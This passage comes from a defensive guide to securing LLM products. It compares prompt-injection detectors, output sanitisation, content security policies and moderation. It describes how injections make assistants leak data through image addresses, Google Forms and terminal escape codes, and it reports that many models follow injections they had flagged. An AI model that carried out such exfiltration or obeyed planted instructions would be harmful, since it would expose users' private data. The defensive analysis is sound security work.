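| Claude Opus 5.5 | 800 | 40,300 | 2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 965 | 143,000 | 0.7% |

GPT-6 Astra catches more attacks than Opus 5.5 and has a higher F1, but its flags are correct about a third as often as Opus 5.5's. F1 does not reflect this difference when it is measured on a test with equal numbers of attacks and harmless inputs. BrowseSafe-Guard's false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1% for half of its flags to be correct.

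The rate of one in 1,000 is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. If 5.3% of all pages contained attacks, about 80% of BrowseSafe-Guard's flags would be right. That 5.3% is the nearest figure in the paper by Chen and colleagues, who found 58,036 real injections among 1,092,957 candidates but did not measure how common injections are across all the pages the agent read. The candidates had already triggered a classifier or matched a pattern, so the share among ordinary pages must be much lower. The 5.3% is closer to a measure of how often an initial flag was correct, and in that sense it is not far from the 7% in the table.

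A flag that is right 7% of the time is still useful. It raises the chance of an attack about seventyfold, and a page that passes has roughly a one in 49,000 chance of containing one. But a flag is too unreliable to treat as a confirmed attack. If the shop received 1,000 emails a day and one was an attack, it could expect one true flag and 13 or 14 false ones. Restricting the assistant's permissions when it handles flagged emails would still make sense, but deleting those emails would lose a dozen customers' complaints every day.

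Chen and colleagues put the detector BrowseSafe-Guard in front of an agent running on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and replaced each flagged page with a notice. The detector flagged 6.93% of clean pages, and the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed fell from 97.85% to 91.21%.

False alarms can block a larger share of tasks when each task involves several checks, because a single flag can stop a task. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, replayed the tool calls from AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel and banking tasks, with no attacks included, and ran fifteen detectors on the outputs. PIGuard flagged 29.5% of these harmless outputs, including a message confirming that a password had been updated, which it gave the highest possible score, 1.00. These flags would have blocked 59.8% of the tasks.

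### Models that follow what they flag

The best general models recognise most injections, but Chen and colleagues' results are a good argument for keeping a separate check rather than relying on the assistant to notice attacks as it works.

Fifteen of the models received a legitimate task on each attacked page, and another model judged whether the response or any tool call followed the injection. In a separate call, each of the fifteen had classified the Markdown version of the same page. Models followed an injection in 11,035 cases, and in 8,182 of those (74.15%), the same model had flagged the page in the separate call.

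Claude Sonnet 5 both flagged and followed the injection on 19.74% of pages, Claude Opus 5.5 on 15.83%, and GPT-6 Astra on 1.59%. The task instructions required the models to finish every step without pausing for confirmation, which may have made them more compliant than they would be in a cautious product. The judge also counted partial compliance, such as adopting an answer format specified only in the injection, so many of these cases were less serious than leaking an address.

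The shop should therefore check for injections in a separate call before the assistant reads the email, and ordinary code should act on the result. Even with the same model doing both jobs, such a call could have caught about three quarters of the cases in which a model went on to follow the injection. A system prompt that asks the assistant to watch for injections doesn't offer the same protection, because nothing stops the assistant from continuing after it detects one.

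The 74.15% figure somewhat overstates how well the separate call works. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the fifteen models, flagged 69% of clean Markdown pages, and a model that flags most inputs will have flagged most of the injections it later follows. The test also used fixed attacks, and attack success rates rose sharply when the team let an automated attacker revise them.

### Harmless text with suspicious words

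Some detectors react mainly to words that are common in attacks, so they can flag a harmless message such as "please ignore my previous email, I found the receipt". Researchers call this over-defence. NotInject, a set of 339 harmless texts, tests for it, and Munirathinam's looser matching raised false alarms on this set.

Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, built the set by ranking words by how often they appeared in a collection of attacks and, separately, in a collection of ordinary requests. Words that ranked much higher among the attacks became candidates, and a language model and three human reviewers removed the irrelevant ones. GPT-4o mini then wrote 113 harmless texts containing one of the remaining words, 113 containing two and 113 containing three, and people checked the results. In a typical text, a programmer asks whether she can ignore a warning in her code.

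Li and Liu compared these false alarms with the share of attacks that each detector caught in two other collections:

| Detector | NotInject texts flagged | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard, first version (Meta) | 99.1% | 97.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 43.4% | 48.6% |
| GPT-4o with instructions | 13.3% | 79.1% |
| PIGuard | 12.7% | 77.4% |
| Lakera Guard | 12.4% | 53.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 (Meta) | 0.3% | 28.3% |

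Meta's first Prompt Guard flagged 336 of the 339 harmless texts, so its 97.1% recall is very little evidence that it can tell attacks from harmless text. Llama Guard 3, which is a content moderation model, rarely flagged anything in this test, including the attacks.

PIGuard is Li and Liu's own detector, which they first called InjecGuard. They trained a small classifier in the usual way, then gave it every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token can't be an attack, so any token the classifier flagged revealed a bias. They had GPT-4o mini write 1,000 harmless texts using random combinations of the flagged tokens, added these texts to the training data, and retrained the classifier from scratch.

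The classifier originally passed 64.3% of the NotInject texts. Continuing to train it on the new examples raised this only to 68.1%, while retraining it from scratch raised it to 87.3%. Recall also rose slightly, from 76.0% to 77.4%. A more conventional method of reducing the classifier's reliance on single words had almost the same effect on false alarms but cut recall to 65.5%.

This success may overstate how well PIGuard handles other harmless text, because the same model wrote both the corrective examples and the test, each time putting one, two or three suspicious words in each text. PIGuard may have learned to let through that sort of text in particular.

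Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, tested detectors on 1,472 harmless prompts about security, system prompts and related subjects. They wrote 600 of these and took 872 from public collections. Their best classifier had an F1 above 98 on ordinary test data, yet it flagged 31% of the public prompts. Adding harmless but suspicious-looking examples to its training data nearly eliminated the false alarms on the prompts they had written, but most of those on the public prompts remained. They deliberately chose difficult subjects, so 31% is not an estimate for a typical product. A product whose users rarely discuss security would have a lower rate than a forum for security engineers.

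Shire and Kim tried the whole range of thresholds and found none that kept F1 at 95 or above while flagging no more than 10% of the public prompts. The lowest average flagging rate at that F1 was 22.6%. In the one training run they examined closely, about a third of the suspicious-looking prompts scored 0.9 or more, as high as real attacks, so raising the threshold enough to pass them would have let the attacks through too.

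In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), several newer detectors flagged none or almost none of the harmless texts in NotInject, although the false alarm rate of one called Granite rose from 1.8% on texts with one suspicious word to 10.6% on texts with three. A low false alarm rate on NotInject is now fairly easy to achieve, and a detector can achieve it while missing most attacks, as Llama Guard 3 does.

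### Why a good score may not carry over

Liu set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 1% of the harmless texts in each benchmark. The PIGuard detector then caught 95.1% of the injections in BIPIA, a benchmark of emails, tables and code, but 2.1% of those in AgentDojo.

PIGuard's training data explains the difference. Liu found 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs in its published training set. These contained attack strings from the same source as those in the test, inside the same kinds of document, but not the exact strings tested. Training on an attack's wording alone did not help. The training set also included 53 of the 62 attacks from a third collection, as short prompts. When Liu placed all 62 inside product names returned by a shopping tool, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs containing attacks from its training set and 55.8% of those containing the other nine.

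Across all fifteen detectors, ranking by recall on BIPIA did not predict ranking on AgentDojo. False-positive rates were more consistent. Detectors that flagged many harmless tool outputs in AgentDojo tended to do the same in τ-bench, a simulation of customer service for a retailer and an airline. But a detector that rarely flagged ordinary prose could still flag many harmless tool outputs. ProtectAI v2 flagged 1.2% of business emails and 66.9% of the τ-bench outputs, which are structured database records.

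Horizon-Labs' detector did best on both sets of agent tasks, catching 82.2% of the attacks in AgentDojo and all of them in τ-bench, with almost no false alarms. It was trained on injections in documents and tool responses, and Liu found no overlap between its training data and the tests. On BIPIA, it caught only 37.7% of the attacks. Meta's Prompt Guard 2 also had very few false alarms on agent tasks, and its larger version caught 69.4% of the attacks in AgentDojo and 57.9% in τ-bench. Munirathinam suspects that many published claims of false-positive rates below 1% arise because the training and test texts often come from the same source.

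### How threshold tuning flatters a score

Another weakness of published scores is that testers can choose the detector's threshold after seeing the results.

Suppose a company tests its detector on chat prompts and on emails. Harmless chat prompts score below 0.3, and attacks in chat score above 0.4. Emails contain more requests, so harmless ones score up to 0.7 and attacks score above 0.8. The company can report perfect results on both by setting the threshold at 0.35 for chat prompts and 0.75 for emails. A customer who uses a single threshold can't reproduce those results. At 0.35 the detector flags harmless emails, and at 0.75 it misses chat attacks that score between 0.4 and 0.75.

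A real product can reasonably use different thresholds for chat and email if the team sets them beforehand on data separate from the test set. If a threshold is chosen on the same texts used to compute the score, it is fitted to the quirks of those texts. In *Gate AI*, Goehausen and Sousa (2026) identify this as one of two common faults in published evaluations, along with omitting the false-positive rate at which the detector achieved its score.

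They tested their own company's detector on 16 public datasets with a single threshold, chosen to give the best F1 while flagging no more than 1% of harmless texts overall. To compare it with competitors, they instead adjusted the threshold on each dataset to match the competitor's false-positive rate, which they acknowledge slightly overstates their own F1. Liu set his 1% thresholds on the same harmless texts he used for the test, which also favours the detectors, so PIGuard's 2.1% on AgentDojo is, if anything, too high.

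Even an honestly chosen threshold may not suit a different version of the same detector, so a threshold copied from another paper is unreliable. Shire and Kim trained one classifier five times, changing only the random starting point, and chose the threshold with the best F1 each time. The five thresholds ranged from 0.01 to 0.904, although the F1 scores were nearly identical.

Longer documents can also trigger more false alarms, since each extra segment scanned is another chance of one. The detector in *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) scans a 2,000-word document in 402 windows. If the windows were independent, keeping false alarms to 1% of such documents would require a false-positive rate of about 0.0025% per window. The detector ranked attacked documents above harmless ones almost perfectly at every length. But its false-positive rate at a fixed threshold of 0.5 rose with length, so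 an F1 score at that threshold mostly reflects the choice of threshold.

*Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) tested three detectors, ProtectAI v2 and the two sizes of Prompt Guard 2, as a customer would use them. It set each detector's threshold to flag about 1% of the harmless prompts in one dataset, then kept that threshold when testing other kinds of attack. The detectors missed between 1% and 97% of attacks, depending on the detector and the dataset.

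False-positive rates can change just as much between curated test prompts and real ones. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) examined jailbreak detectors that read a model's internal activity, with thresholds set to flag 5% of the harmless prompts in a curated collection. One detector flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of harmless prompts from real users, depending on the model it was monitoring. Of the 20 combinations of detector and model, 19 exceeded the 5% target. Thresholds set on one collection of real users' prompts carried over better to another, though still not exactly, which is a good reason for the shop to set its own thresholds on real customer emails.

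## How does output sanitisation differ from an input guardrail?

An input guardrail needs a threshold because it has to estimate whether a text is an attack, and the estimate can be wrong. Output sanitisation doesn't need that estimate. The developer works out what the sink (the program that receives the model's output) could do with a piece of text, and writes ordinary code to rule out anything unsafe. If the assistant's reply contains web code, for example, the shop's page should display that code as text, whether an attacker wanted it there, an honest customer asked for it or the model added it by mistake.

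A product can have one check without the other. MITRE's *Improper Validation of Generative AI Output*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, covers products that don't adequately check a generative model's output against their security, content or privacy policies. The copy of the entry at CVE Find gives a real example of a chat interface for ChatGPT that validated its input but not the model's output, which allowed unwanted code to run in users' browsers.

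### What OWASP warns about

*LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling*, the best-known description of the problem, covers products that pass a model's output to other software without enough validation or sanitisation. It is part of a list of ten risks that the non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) publishes for developers. Anyone who can influence the prompt can influence the output, so a program that acts on the output without checking it gives that person indirect access to functions they were not meant to use.

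The harms on OWASP's list all predate language models. Two occur in browsers. In cross-site scripting, an attacker's code runs inside a page the user trusts and can do whatever the page can do. In cross-site request forgery, the browser sends an unwanted request, such as one that changes an account setting, to a site that already recognises the user. The other harms affect the servers behind the product. An attacker might get a server to fetch an address on the company's internal network (server-side request forgery), gain permissions they shouldn't have, or run their own commands on the server.

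OWASP distinguishes improper output handling from overreliance, which means trusting a model's accuracy too much. Improper output handling can do damage before anyone reads the answer.

The entry fell from second place in the list's first edition, where it was called "insecure output handling", to tenth in the edition of August 2026. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's summary, three quarters of the new ranking comes from a vote among practitioners and one quarter from a collection of 7,714 incidents. The fall is therefore weak evidence that these flaws have become rarer, and Invicti attributes it to the other risks becoming more urgent. The entry now also covers terminals, and programs that automatically load whatever a model's output refers to.

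### Text in a web page

The employee reads the assistant's reply in a browser, which builds the page from HTML. HTML mixes ordinary text with elements, written in angle brackets, that make a word bold, load a picture or run a script. If the shop inserts the reply into its page unchanged, the browser can't distinguish the shop's elements from the model's.

Escaping replaces characters that have a special meaning in HTML with codes that the browser displays as ordinary characters. `<` becomes `&lt;`, `>` becomes `&gt;` and `&` becomes `&amp;`. The program has to replace the ampersands first. Otherwise it would also replace the ampersand in each `&lt;` it had just written, and the employee would see `&lt;` on the page instead of `<`.

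Those three codes are enough for the body of a page. Inside a quoted attribute, such as the description of a picture, the shop's software must also escape quotation marks. Link addresses need a different check, because browsers will run code from certain kinds of address that contain no brackets or quotation marks. The shop should accept only the kinds it needs, such as ordinary secure web addresses. OWASP recommends choosing the encoding according to where the output will appear, and a developer who uses the same encoding everywhere can easily leave a gap.

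Escaping everything would be safest, but the shop's replies would lose their formatting. Models usually write in Markdown, which marks bold text with asterisks and links with brackets, and the shop has to convert this to HTML. It then passes the HTML through a sanitiser, a program that splits it into elements and keeps only those on an allow-list. For a support reply, the list might contain paragraphs, bold text, bullet points, links and code samples. Scripts and forms aren't on it, so the sanitiser removes them without needing to recognise them as dangerous. A list of forbidden elements would be riskier, since the developer would have to identify every harmful element and update the list as browsers changed.

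The sanitiser has to run after the Markdown converter because the converter produces HTML. Many converters also pass through any HTML in the Markdown unless the developer turns this off.

### Images that load themselves

A browser fetches an image as soon as it displays the page, without any action from the user. It sends a request to the server named in the image's address, including the rest of the address so the server can find the image. Servers commonly log these addresses.

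An image address can also contain text that isn't needed to find the image. If an injection makes the model write an address on the attacker's server that includes another customer's postcode, the employee's browser sends the postcode to that server when it displays the reply, without anyone clicking anything. Even if the employee notices that the draft looks odd and doesn't send it, the browser has already sent the postcode.

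Microsoft (2025) describes exfiltration as one of the most widely reported effects of indirect injection, and lists images first among the techniques. Willison, in *GitHub Copilot Chat*, explains that a chat product is vulnerable when it has access to private data, reads untrusted text and displays Markdown images. He had already seen the same flaw in ChatGPT, Google Bard, Writer.com, Amazon Q and Google NotebookLM. *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, from the security blog Embrace The Red, counts dozens of cases since the blog's author reported the problem to OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023.

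The simplest fix is not to load external images. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) explains that Gemini's sanitiser identifies external image addresses and doesn't display the images, which prevents the image leak in EchoLeak, a well-known attack of this kind. GitHub disabled images from untrusted domains. The security company PromptArmor would allow an external image if the user approved it after seeing the full address. The shop's replies don't need images, so the shop can leave them off the allow-list.

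Links are less urgent because they send nothing until someone clicks. But an employee may well click a link labelled "tracking details", and its address can contain private data just as an image's can. The shop could keep links to its own site and its couriers' sites, and turn all others into plain text. Google is more permissive and removes links that its Safe Browsing service identifies as unsafe, leaving the words "suspicious link removed". This keeps more useful links in a summary, but a new malicious site could get through if the service doesn't recognise it.

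### When a trusted domain isn't enough

An allow-list of domains can fail even when every domain on it belongs to a reputable company. In January 2026, Willison described an attack on Superhuman's email assistant, which could load images from a Google domain. Google Forms runs on the same domain and saves data submitted through a URL, so an attacker could create a form and collect whatever the assistant sent to it. An injection in one email led the assistant to send the form the contents of dozens of other emails, including financial, legal and medical ones. Superhuman treated the report as a high priority and fixed the flaw.

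OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) gives two further objections to lists of trusted sites. Many legitimate sites redirect visitors, so a request that starts at a trusted address can end at an attacker's. Strict lists also produce frequent warnings about harmless sites, and people learn to click through the warnings.

OpenAI therefore checks the exact address. A separate crawler, with no access to anyone's conversations, records addresses that are already public. When ChatGPT is about to load a page or image automatically, the product looks for the address in that record. An address found there was published independently of the user's conversation, so it is unlikely to contain the user's secrets. An address that the model has just built around a customer's postcode would almost certainly be missing. If the address is missing, the product tells the agent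 to try another site or warns the user before loading it.

OpenAI and Embrace The Red both acknowledge that the check doesn't close the channel completely, since the choice of which public address to load can reveal a little information. The check also has to be present in every version of a product. OpenAI introduced an earlier check on addresses in December 2023, but Embrace The Red found that the macOS and iOS apps lacked it.

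### A second barrier in the browser

A content security policy can stop an outside image from loading even if the sanitiser misses it. The draft standard, W3C's *Content Security Policy Level 3* (2026), defines it as a way for developers to control what a page can fetch or execute. The shop's server sends the policy with the page, and the browser enforces it. A short policy for the assistant's page might be:

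`default-src 'self'; form-action 'self'`

Here `'self'` means the server that the page came from. The first rule covers images, scripts, fonts and most other things a page loads. If a reply contains an image on an outside server, the browser checks the address against the rule and doesn't request the image. The rule also blocks scripts that someone has inserted into the page's text, which is why OWASP recommends a strict policy as a defence against cross-site scripting.

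Developers can set a separate rule for images, `img-src`. Without it, images follow the default rule, and if there is no default rule, they can load from anywhere, according to the policy guide CentralCSP. Some rules never follow the default. web.dev's *Content security policy* lists `form-action`, which controls where forms may send data, among the rules that allow everything when omitted. A developer who wrote only the first half of the shop's policy would have blocked outside images but not forms that send data to an outside site.

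Microsoft fixed Bing Chat in 2023 with a content security policy. Embrace The Red's *Bing Chat* reports that the policy still allowed images from four Bing domains, which the product needed for pictures it created, and that the author's earlier tests no longer worked.

The policy governs only what the page loads in a browser. The employee can still follow a link, and the policy doesn't affect requests that the shop's own server makes for the assistant. Those requests need a separate list of permitted destinations. A vulnerability record in GCVE's *Improper Validation of Generative AI Output* describes an AI plugin for the team chat product Mattermost that didn't restrict which domains it would contact for the model, so a user could extract data from servers that the victim could access.

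### One reply, from Markdown to HTML

Suppose another email about a broken kettle asks for a refund and for the code to show the shop's logo on a blog. It also contains an injection that the input guardrail misses. The model's draft, in Markdown, has four parts:

- a sentence confirming a refund of `**£40**`
- a link to the shop's returns page
- the code for the logo, `<img src="logo.png">`
- an image on an unknown server, with another customer's postcode in its address

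The shop has set its converter to escape any HTML in the Markdown. The converter makes the sum between asterisks bold and the link clickable. It turns the logo code into `&lt;img src="logo.png"&gt;`, which the browser displays as text. The Markdown image becomes a real image element, because the converter treats it like any other picture.

The sanitiser then compares each element with the allow-list. Paragraphs, bold text and links are on it. Images aren't, so the sanitiser deletes the image element along with its address. A last check confirms that the remaining link leads to the shop's own site. The page receives this:

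```html
<p>We have refunded <strong>£40</strong>.
See our <a href="/returns">returns page</a>.</p>
<p>To show our logo, use this code:
&lt;img src="logo.png"&gt;</p>
```

The employee sees a normal reply with a line of code in it. The code contains an image element, as the attack did. The shop's software displayed the code as text and had no permission to display the attack's image, so it didn't need to classify either one as malicious or safe.

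If the employee sends the reply, the recipient's email program becomes another sink. The shop has to sanitise the reply again for that program, because text made safe for the shop's own page may not be safe in an email. OWASP warns about unescaped model output in email templates.

### Databases

To answer a question about an order, the assistant may need to look it up. If the model supplies only an order number, the shop can use the parameterised queries that guard against SQL injection. Each question mark here stands for a value:

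`SELECT status, total FROM orders WHERE customer_id = ? AND order_id = ?`

The shop should take the customer number from the case the employee opened, and only the order number from the model. If the model supplied both, an injection could lead it to fetch another customer's order with a valid query.

Parameters don't help if the model writes the whole query, as it does in tools that let staff question a database in plain English. In one of OWASP's scenarios, a user deletes every table without any injection, just by asking such a tool to do it, because nothing checks the query before the database runs it. A developer can avoid this by writing a set of fixed queries for the model to choose from. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre, a government body, also suggests strict query builders, which assemble a query from approved parts.

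The assistant should connect to the database through an account with few rights. If the account can only read two tables, the database will reject any deletion, however the query was produced.

### Shells, files and generated code

A command shell runs the commands it receives, and programming functions such as `eval` run text as code. Sending model output straight to either can let an attacker take control of the machine. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre advises against ever running model output automatically, and recommends requiring a person's approval for scripts and other risky actions.

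Most products don't need the model to write commands. If the shop wants the assistant to print return labels, it can offer the model a `print_label` function and pass the order number to that function as a separate value. No shell interprets the number, so stray punctuation in it does nothing. File names also need a check, because a path that the model writes might lead out of the intended folder. The code should work out the full path and refuse any that ends up elsewhere.

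Other products are designed to run code written by a model. They need a sandbox, a restricted environment that keeps the code away from passwords, customer data and, if possible, the internet. OpenAI runs the small applications that people build with ChatGPT in a sandbox that detects unexpected communications and asks for the user's consent. Code in a sandbox can still return a wrong answer or ruin any files stored there, so what the developer puts in the sandbox matters as much as its restrictions.

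### Structured data

When the assistant proposes a refund, it produces structured data with a named field for each detail. A schema defines what a valid proposal looks like. The shop's schema might require an eight-digit order number, an amount above £0 and no more than £200, and a reason from a list of four. It might also forbid any other field. Ordinary code checks the proposal against the schema and rejects it if it doesn't match. The code would reject a proposal with an extra field naming a different bank card, even if the shop had never thought of that trick.

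A schema might have prevented another of OWASP's scenarios. In it, a chatbot passes its unchecked answer to an extension that also offers administrative functions, and the extension shuts down for maintenance. If the schema had listed only the functions a chatbot needs, the shutdown request would have failed validation.

Validation checks only the form of the data. A £40 refund for a £25 order fits the schema, so the shop still has to compare the refund with the order total. A free-text field, such as a note to the customer, can contain almost anything and still be valid, so the page that displays the note has to escape it like any other output.

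### Terminals and invisible characters

Programmers often use language models in a terminal, a window that displays text and accepts commands. Terminals respond to escape codes, sequences of control characters that change colours or move the cursor. MITRE warns that these codes can also clear the screen, create fake prompts and, in some terminals, run code. Embrace The Red's *Terminal DiLLMa* reports that many language models can produce these control characters. In April 2025, Trail of Bits' *Deceiving users with ANSI terminal codes in MCP* found that one version of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, did not filter escape codes from the descriptions and outputs of outside tools.

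The remedy is to delete the control characters or replace them with visible symbols before printing. According to GCVE, the developers of tracing-subscriber, a logging library, fixed such a flaw by escaping the characters. Code that prints a model's answer can remove every control character except line breaks and tabs, then add its own colours.

Unicode, the standard character set for the world's languages, includes invisible characters. Attackers can use them to hide instructions from people, and a model may copy them into a reply that an employee then pastes into another assistant. Removing all of them would break some scripts and emoji that need invisible joining characters. An English-language shop might delete nearly all of them, while a product for Persian or Hindi speakers would have to be more selective.

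### Filters for known secrets

An exact-match filter searches the output for specific text that must never appear, such as a password or an internal discount code. The developer lists this text, and ordinary code checks each answer against the list before delivery. If the code finds a match, it withholds the answer or masks the secret. A developer's notes on the OWASP list, published by bhaskarjha-com, also recommend blocking any output that repeats the system prompt word for word.

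Such a filter can fail on small details. A telephone number can include spaces, brackets or a country code, so the filter should convert every number to one standard form before comparing them. Very short secrets cause false alarms. If a PIN is 4000, the filter will block a reply about a £4000 order. If the product displays the answer as the model writes it, the first half of a secret may be on the screen before the second half arrives, so the filter has to hold back enough text to recognise the longest secret on its list.

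To protect customers' details, the shop can reverse the method. Its code finds every telephone number in a reply and allows only the shop's own number and that of the customer in the open case. This would block a reply containing the previous customer's number, which the polite email asked for.

An exact-match filter catches accidental leaks and simple attacks, but it misses translations, paraphrases, partial copies and numbers written out in words. OWASP's 2026 edition, which Invicti quotes, advises developers to assume that people can discover the hidden text in a prompt, and not to treat any of it as secret. The model can't leak a password in its answers if it never receives the password.

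### Three kinds of check compared

| | What it inspects | Is it deterministic? | What the developer must know in advance | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input guardrail | Text before the model reads it | Only the length limits and pattern rules | What attacks look like | It misses unfamiliar attacks and flags honest requests |
| Content moderation | Requests and answers | Usually not, since a model judges the meaning | Which content the product forbids | It misreads context, and passes attacks that contain nothing offensive |
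| Output sanitisation | Output on its way to a sink | Mostly yes | Every sink, and what each one treats as an instruction | The developer overlooks a sink, picks the wrong encoding or permits too much |

Microsoft prefers deterministic defences where possible, because they can guarantee that a particular attack will fail even though the model is unpredictable. Like David C, Microsoft assumes that some injections will succeed. OWASP assumes this too and tells developers to limit what a model's outputs can reach, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026).

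A sanitiser's guarantee covers only the routes that the developer has thought of. A detector misses only some attacks, but if a sanitiser allows outside images, every attack that uses them succeeds until someone permanently fixes the mistake. Closing one route leaves the others open. When researchers at the security company Tenable saw how thoroughly Google filtered Gemini's images and links, they looked for a way to get data out through Gemini's tools instead.

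### Answers that are safe to display and still wrong

Sanitisation doesn't check whether an answer is true. If the assistant promises a refund in three days when the shop takes ten, the promise reaches the customer unchanged because it contains no code, link or secret. An abusive reply can get through for the same reason. Content moderation might catch the abuse, but probably not the wrong number of days.

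An attacker who wants to influence people may need only a well-formed answer. In February 2026, Microsoft reported that companies had hidden instructions in "Summarize with AI" buttons on the web. When someone clicked a button, the instructions were meant to make that person's assistant remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it first. Microsoft found more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries. If the instructions worked, the assistant would produce an ordinary plain-text recommendation, which any sanitiser should let through.

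The shop can avoid some of these errors by having its code insert the refund amount and the number of days from its own records, so that the model writes only the sentences around them. The employee can check the rest before pressing send. Microsoft relies on a similar step in Outlook, where Copilot drafts an email but the user has to approve and send it.

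## Why moderate both before and after the model runs?

A shop that wants to stop abusive replies needs content moderation as well as sanitisation. It can moderate requests before the model runs, answers afterwards, or both. Because the two checks use different information, each catches some cases that the other can't. Running both costs more and raises more false alarms, and it adds little protection if both checks tend to miss the same cases.

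### What each check has to go on

Moderating a prompt before the model runs can stop a plainly forbidden request before the product's operator pays for an answer or the assistant uses a tool. Microsoft's *Content streaming* says that Azure OpenAI customers pay for evaluating a prompt even if the filter blocks it. If the filter stops an answer partway through, they also pay for everything the model has generated so far.

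Suppose the shop opens its assistant to the public and lets it pass messages to couriers. A customer whose parcel is late tells it to send the driver a violent threat. A pre-flight check can detect the threat and refuse the request. Without that check, the assistant might send the message and then reply, "I've passed that on to the driver." A post-generation check on this reply would run after the driver had received the threat, and it would find nothing wrong with the reply.

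Another customer asks what buyers think of a kettle. The question is harmless, so a pre-flight check passes it. The assistant then retrieves the reviews and quotes racist abuse from one of them in its summary. A post-generation check can catch the abuse because it examines the summary.

The shop could screen each review as the assistant retrieves it, but that wouldn't catch a mistake the model makes itself. If a customer asks how to remove limescale and the model recommends mixing two cleaning products that together give off a poisonous gas, the only harmful text in the exchange is the answer.

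### What a second check adds

Suppose the pre-flight check misses 20% of harmful cases and the post-generation check misses 30%. Out of 1,000 harmful cases, the pre-flight check lets 200 through. If the misses are independent, the post-generation check misses 30% of those 200, so 60 cases (6%) get past both. If it instead misses all 200, then 20% get past both and the second check adds no protection.

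The general rule is:

share missed by both = share missed before generation × share of those also missed afterwards

The published 30% is an average over all harmful cases, but the rule requires the miss rate among cases that have already passed the pre-flight check. That rate could be anything from 0% to 100% in this example. A team can't work it out from two vendors' published rates, so it has to run both checks on the same cases and count how many get past both.

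False alarms add up more predictably. If the pre-flight check wrongly flags 2% of harmless cases, the post-generation check wrongly flags 1%, and their errors are independent, together they wrongly flag 1 − 0.98 × 0.99, or 2.98%. The total would be 3% if the two checks never flagged the same harmless case, and 2% if the pre-flight check had already flagged every harmless case that the post-generation check flags. A shop with 1,000 harmless conversations a day would therefore interrupt between 20 and 30 of them.

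This assumes that either check can block a case on its own. If the product blocks only when both checks flag a case, it raises fewer false alarms but misses more harmful cases. With the same rates and independent errors, it would block 0.02% of harmless cases but miss 44% of harmful ones (1 − 0.8 × 0.7). This arrangement can still work well if the team sets the first check's threshold low enough to flag almost everything suspicious.

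### Why two checks miss the same cases

In practice, the input and output checks are unlikely to make independent errors. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) notes that developers often use a single guardrail for both requests and answers. A guardrail trained without examples of some kind of harm will probably miss that harm in both places. Attackers also disguise forbidden requests, and the model's answer may keep the disguise, which could hide it from the output check too.

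*GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often an output check catches attacks that the input check missed. The test used jailbreak prompts that had drawn harmful answers from ChatGLM3-6B, a model chosen partly for its weak safety training. OpenAI's moderation service missed 56.2% of the prompts. It flagged the answers to only 3.1% of those, which raised its total detection rate from 43.8% to 45.5%. Meta's Llama Guard 4 missed 40.8% of the prompts and flagged the answers to 13.7% of those, which raised its total from 59.2% to 64.8%.

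These results suggest that the misses are strongly correlated, but they don't prove it. A moderator that rarely recognised harmful answers of any kind would produce the same figures. The published results also leave out how the moderator judged answers to the prompts it had already caught. In either case, a customer who ran the same product twice would have gained between two and six percentage points.

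An output check can also help improve the input check. When the output check in Chang and colleagues' own system catches an attack that the input check missed, the system adds the prompt to a store of known attacks. The store started empty, and the input check's detection rate rose from 3.3% to 80% after about 90 attack prompts. The rate rose much less for attacks whose wording varied widely. The system is also slow, adding an average of 6.8 seconds before generation and 3.6 seconds after it.

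### Filters on three commercial platforms

Unit 42's *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?* compares the filters built into three large cloud platforms, which it doesn't name. Unit 42 belongs to Palo Alto Networks, which sells products for protecting AI systems and advertises them on the same page, so it has a commercial interest in finding gaps in the platforms' own filters. Unit 42 finished testing before 10 March 2025, and the filters may well have changed since then.

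The team used the same language model on every platform and set every safety filter to its strictest level. They sent 1,000 harmless prompts, including factual questions, maths problems, requests to review code and innocent uses of words such as "kill". They also sent 123 jailbreaks from a public benchmark, all of which had worked in earlier tests. They turned the input filters off to test the output filters separately.

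| | Platform 1 | Platform 2 | Platform 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless prompts blocked at input, of 1,000 | 1 | 6 | 131 |
| Answers to harmless prompts blocked at output | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Jailbreaks blocked at input, of 123 | 65 | 112 | 114 |
| Harmful answers blocked at output, of 14 | 9 | 13 | 8 |
| Harmful answers missed at output, of 14 | 5 | 1 | 6 |

Platform 3 caught two more jailbreaks at input than Platform 2, but it blocked 125 more harmless prompts. Of its 131 false alarms, 95 were maths questions and 25 were code reviews. A company that saw those results would probably choose a looser setting, which would catch fewer attacks.

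The model's own refusals stopped more jailbreaks than any of the output filters did. With the input filters off, the model refused 109 of the 123 jailbreaks (89%), leaving only 14 harmful answers for the output filters to check. Platform 2's filter caught 93% of them and Platform 3's caught 57%, but with so few answers, each one changes the rate by seven points. The refusals also help explain why the output filters raised so few false alarms, since a model that gives harmless answers to harmless questions leaves little for a filter to flag by mistake.

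Some of Unit 42's figures don't agree. It reports that Platform 1's input filter blocked 65 jailbreaks and missed 51, which adds up to 116 instead of 123. Another of its tables lists only 2, 1 and 0 blocks for the three output filters. The differences between platforms on input are large enough that errors of this size wouldn't erase them, but the output results are less reliable.

The study also doesn't show how well Platform 1's two filters would work together. Five of the jailbreaks that its input filter missed led to harmful answers, and its output filter missed five harmful answers when it ran alone. Unit 42 doesn't report how many prompts these two groups share, so anywhere from zero to five could get past both filters.

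### Anthropic's pair of classifiers

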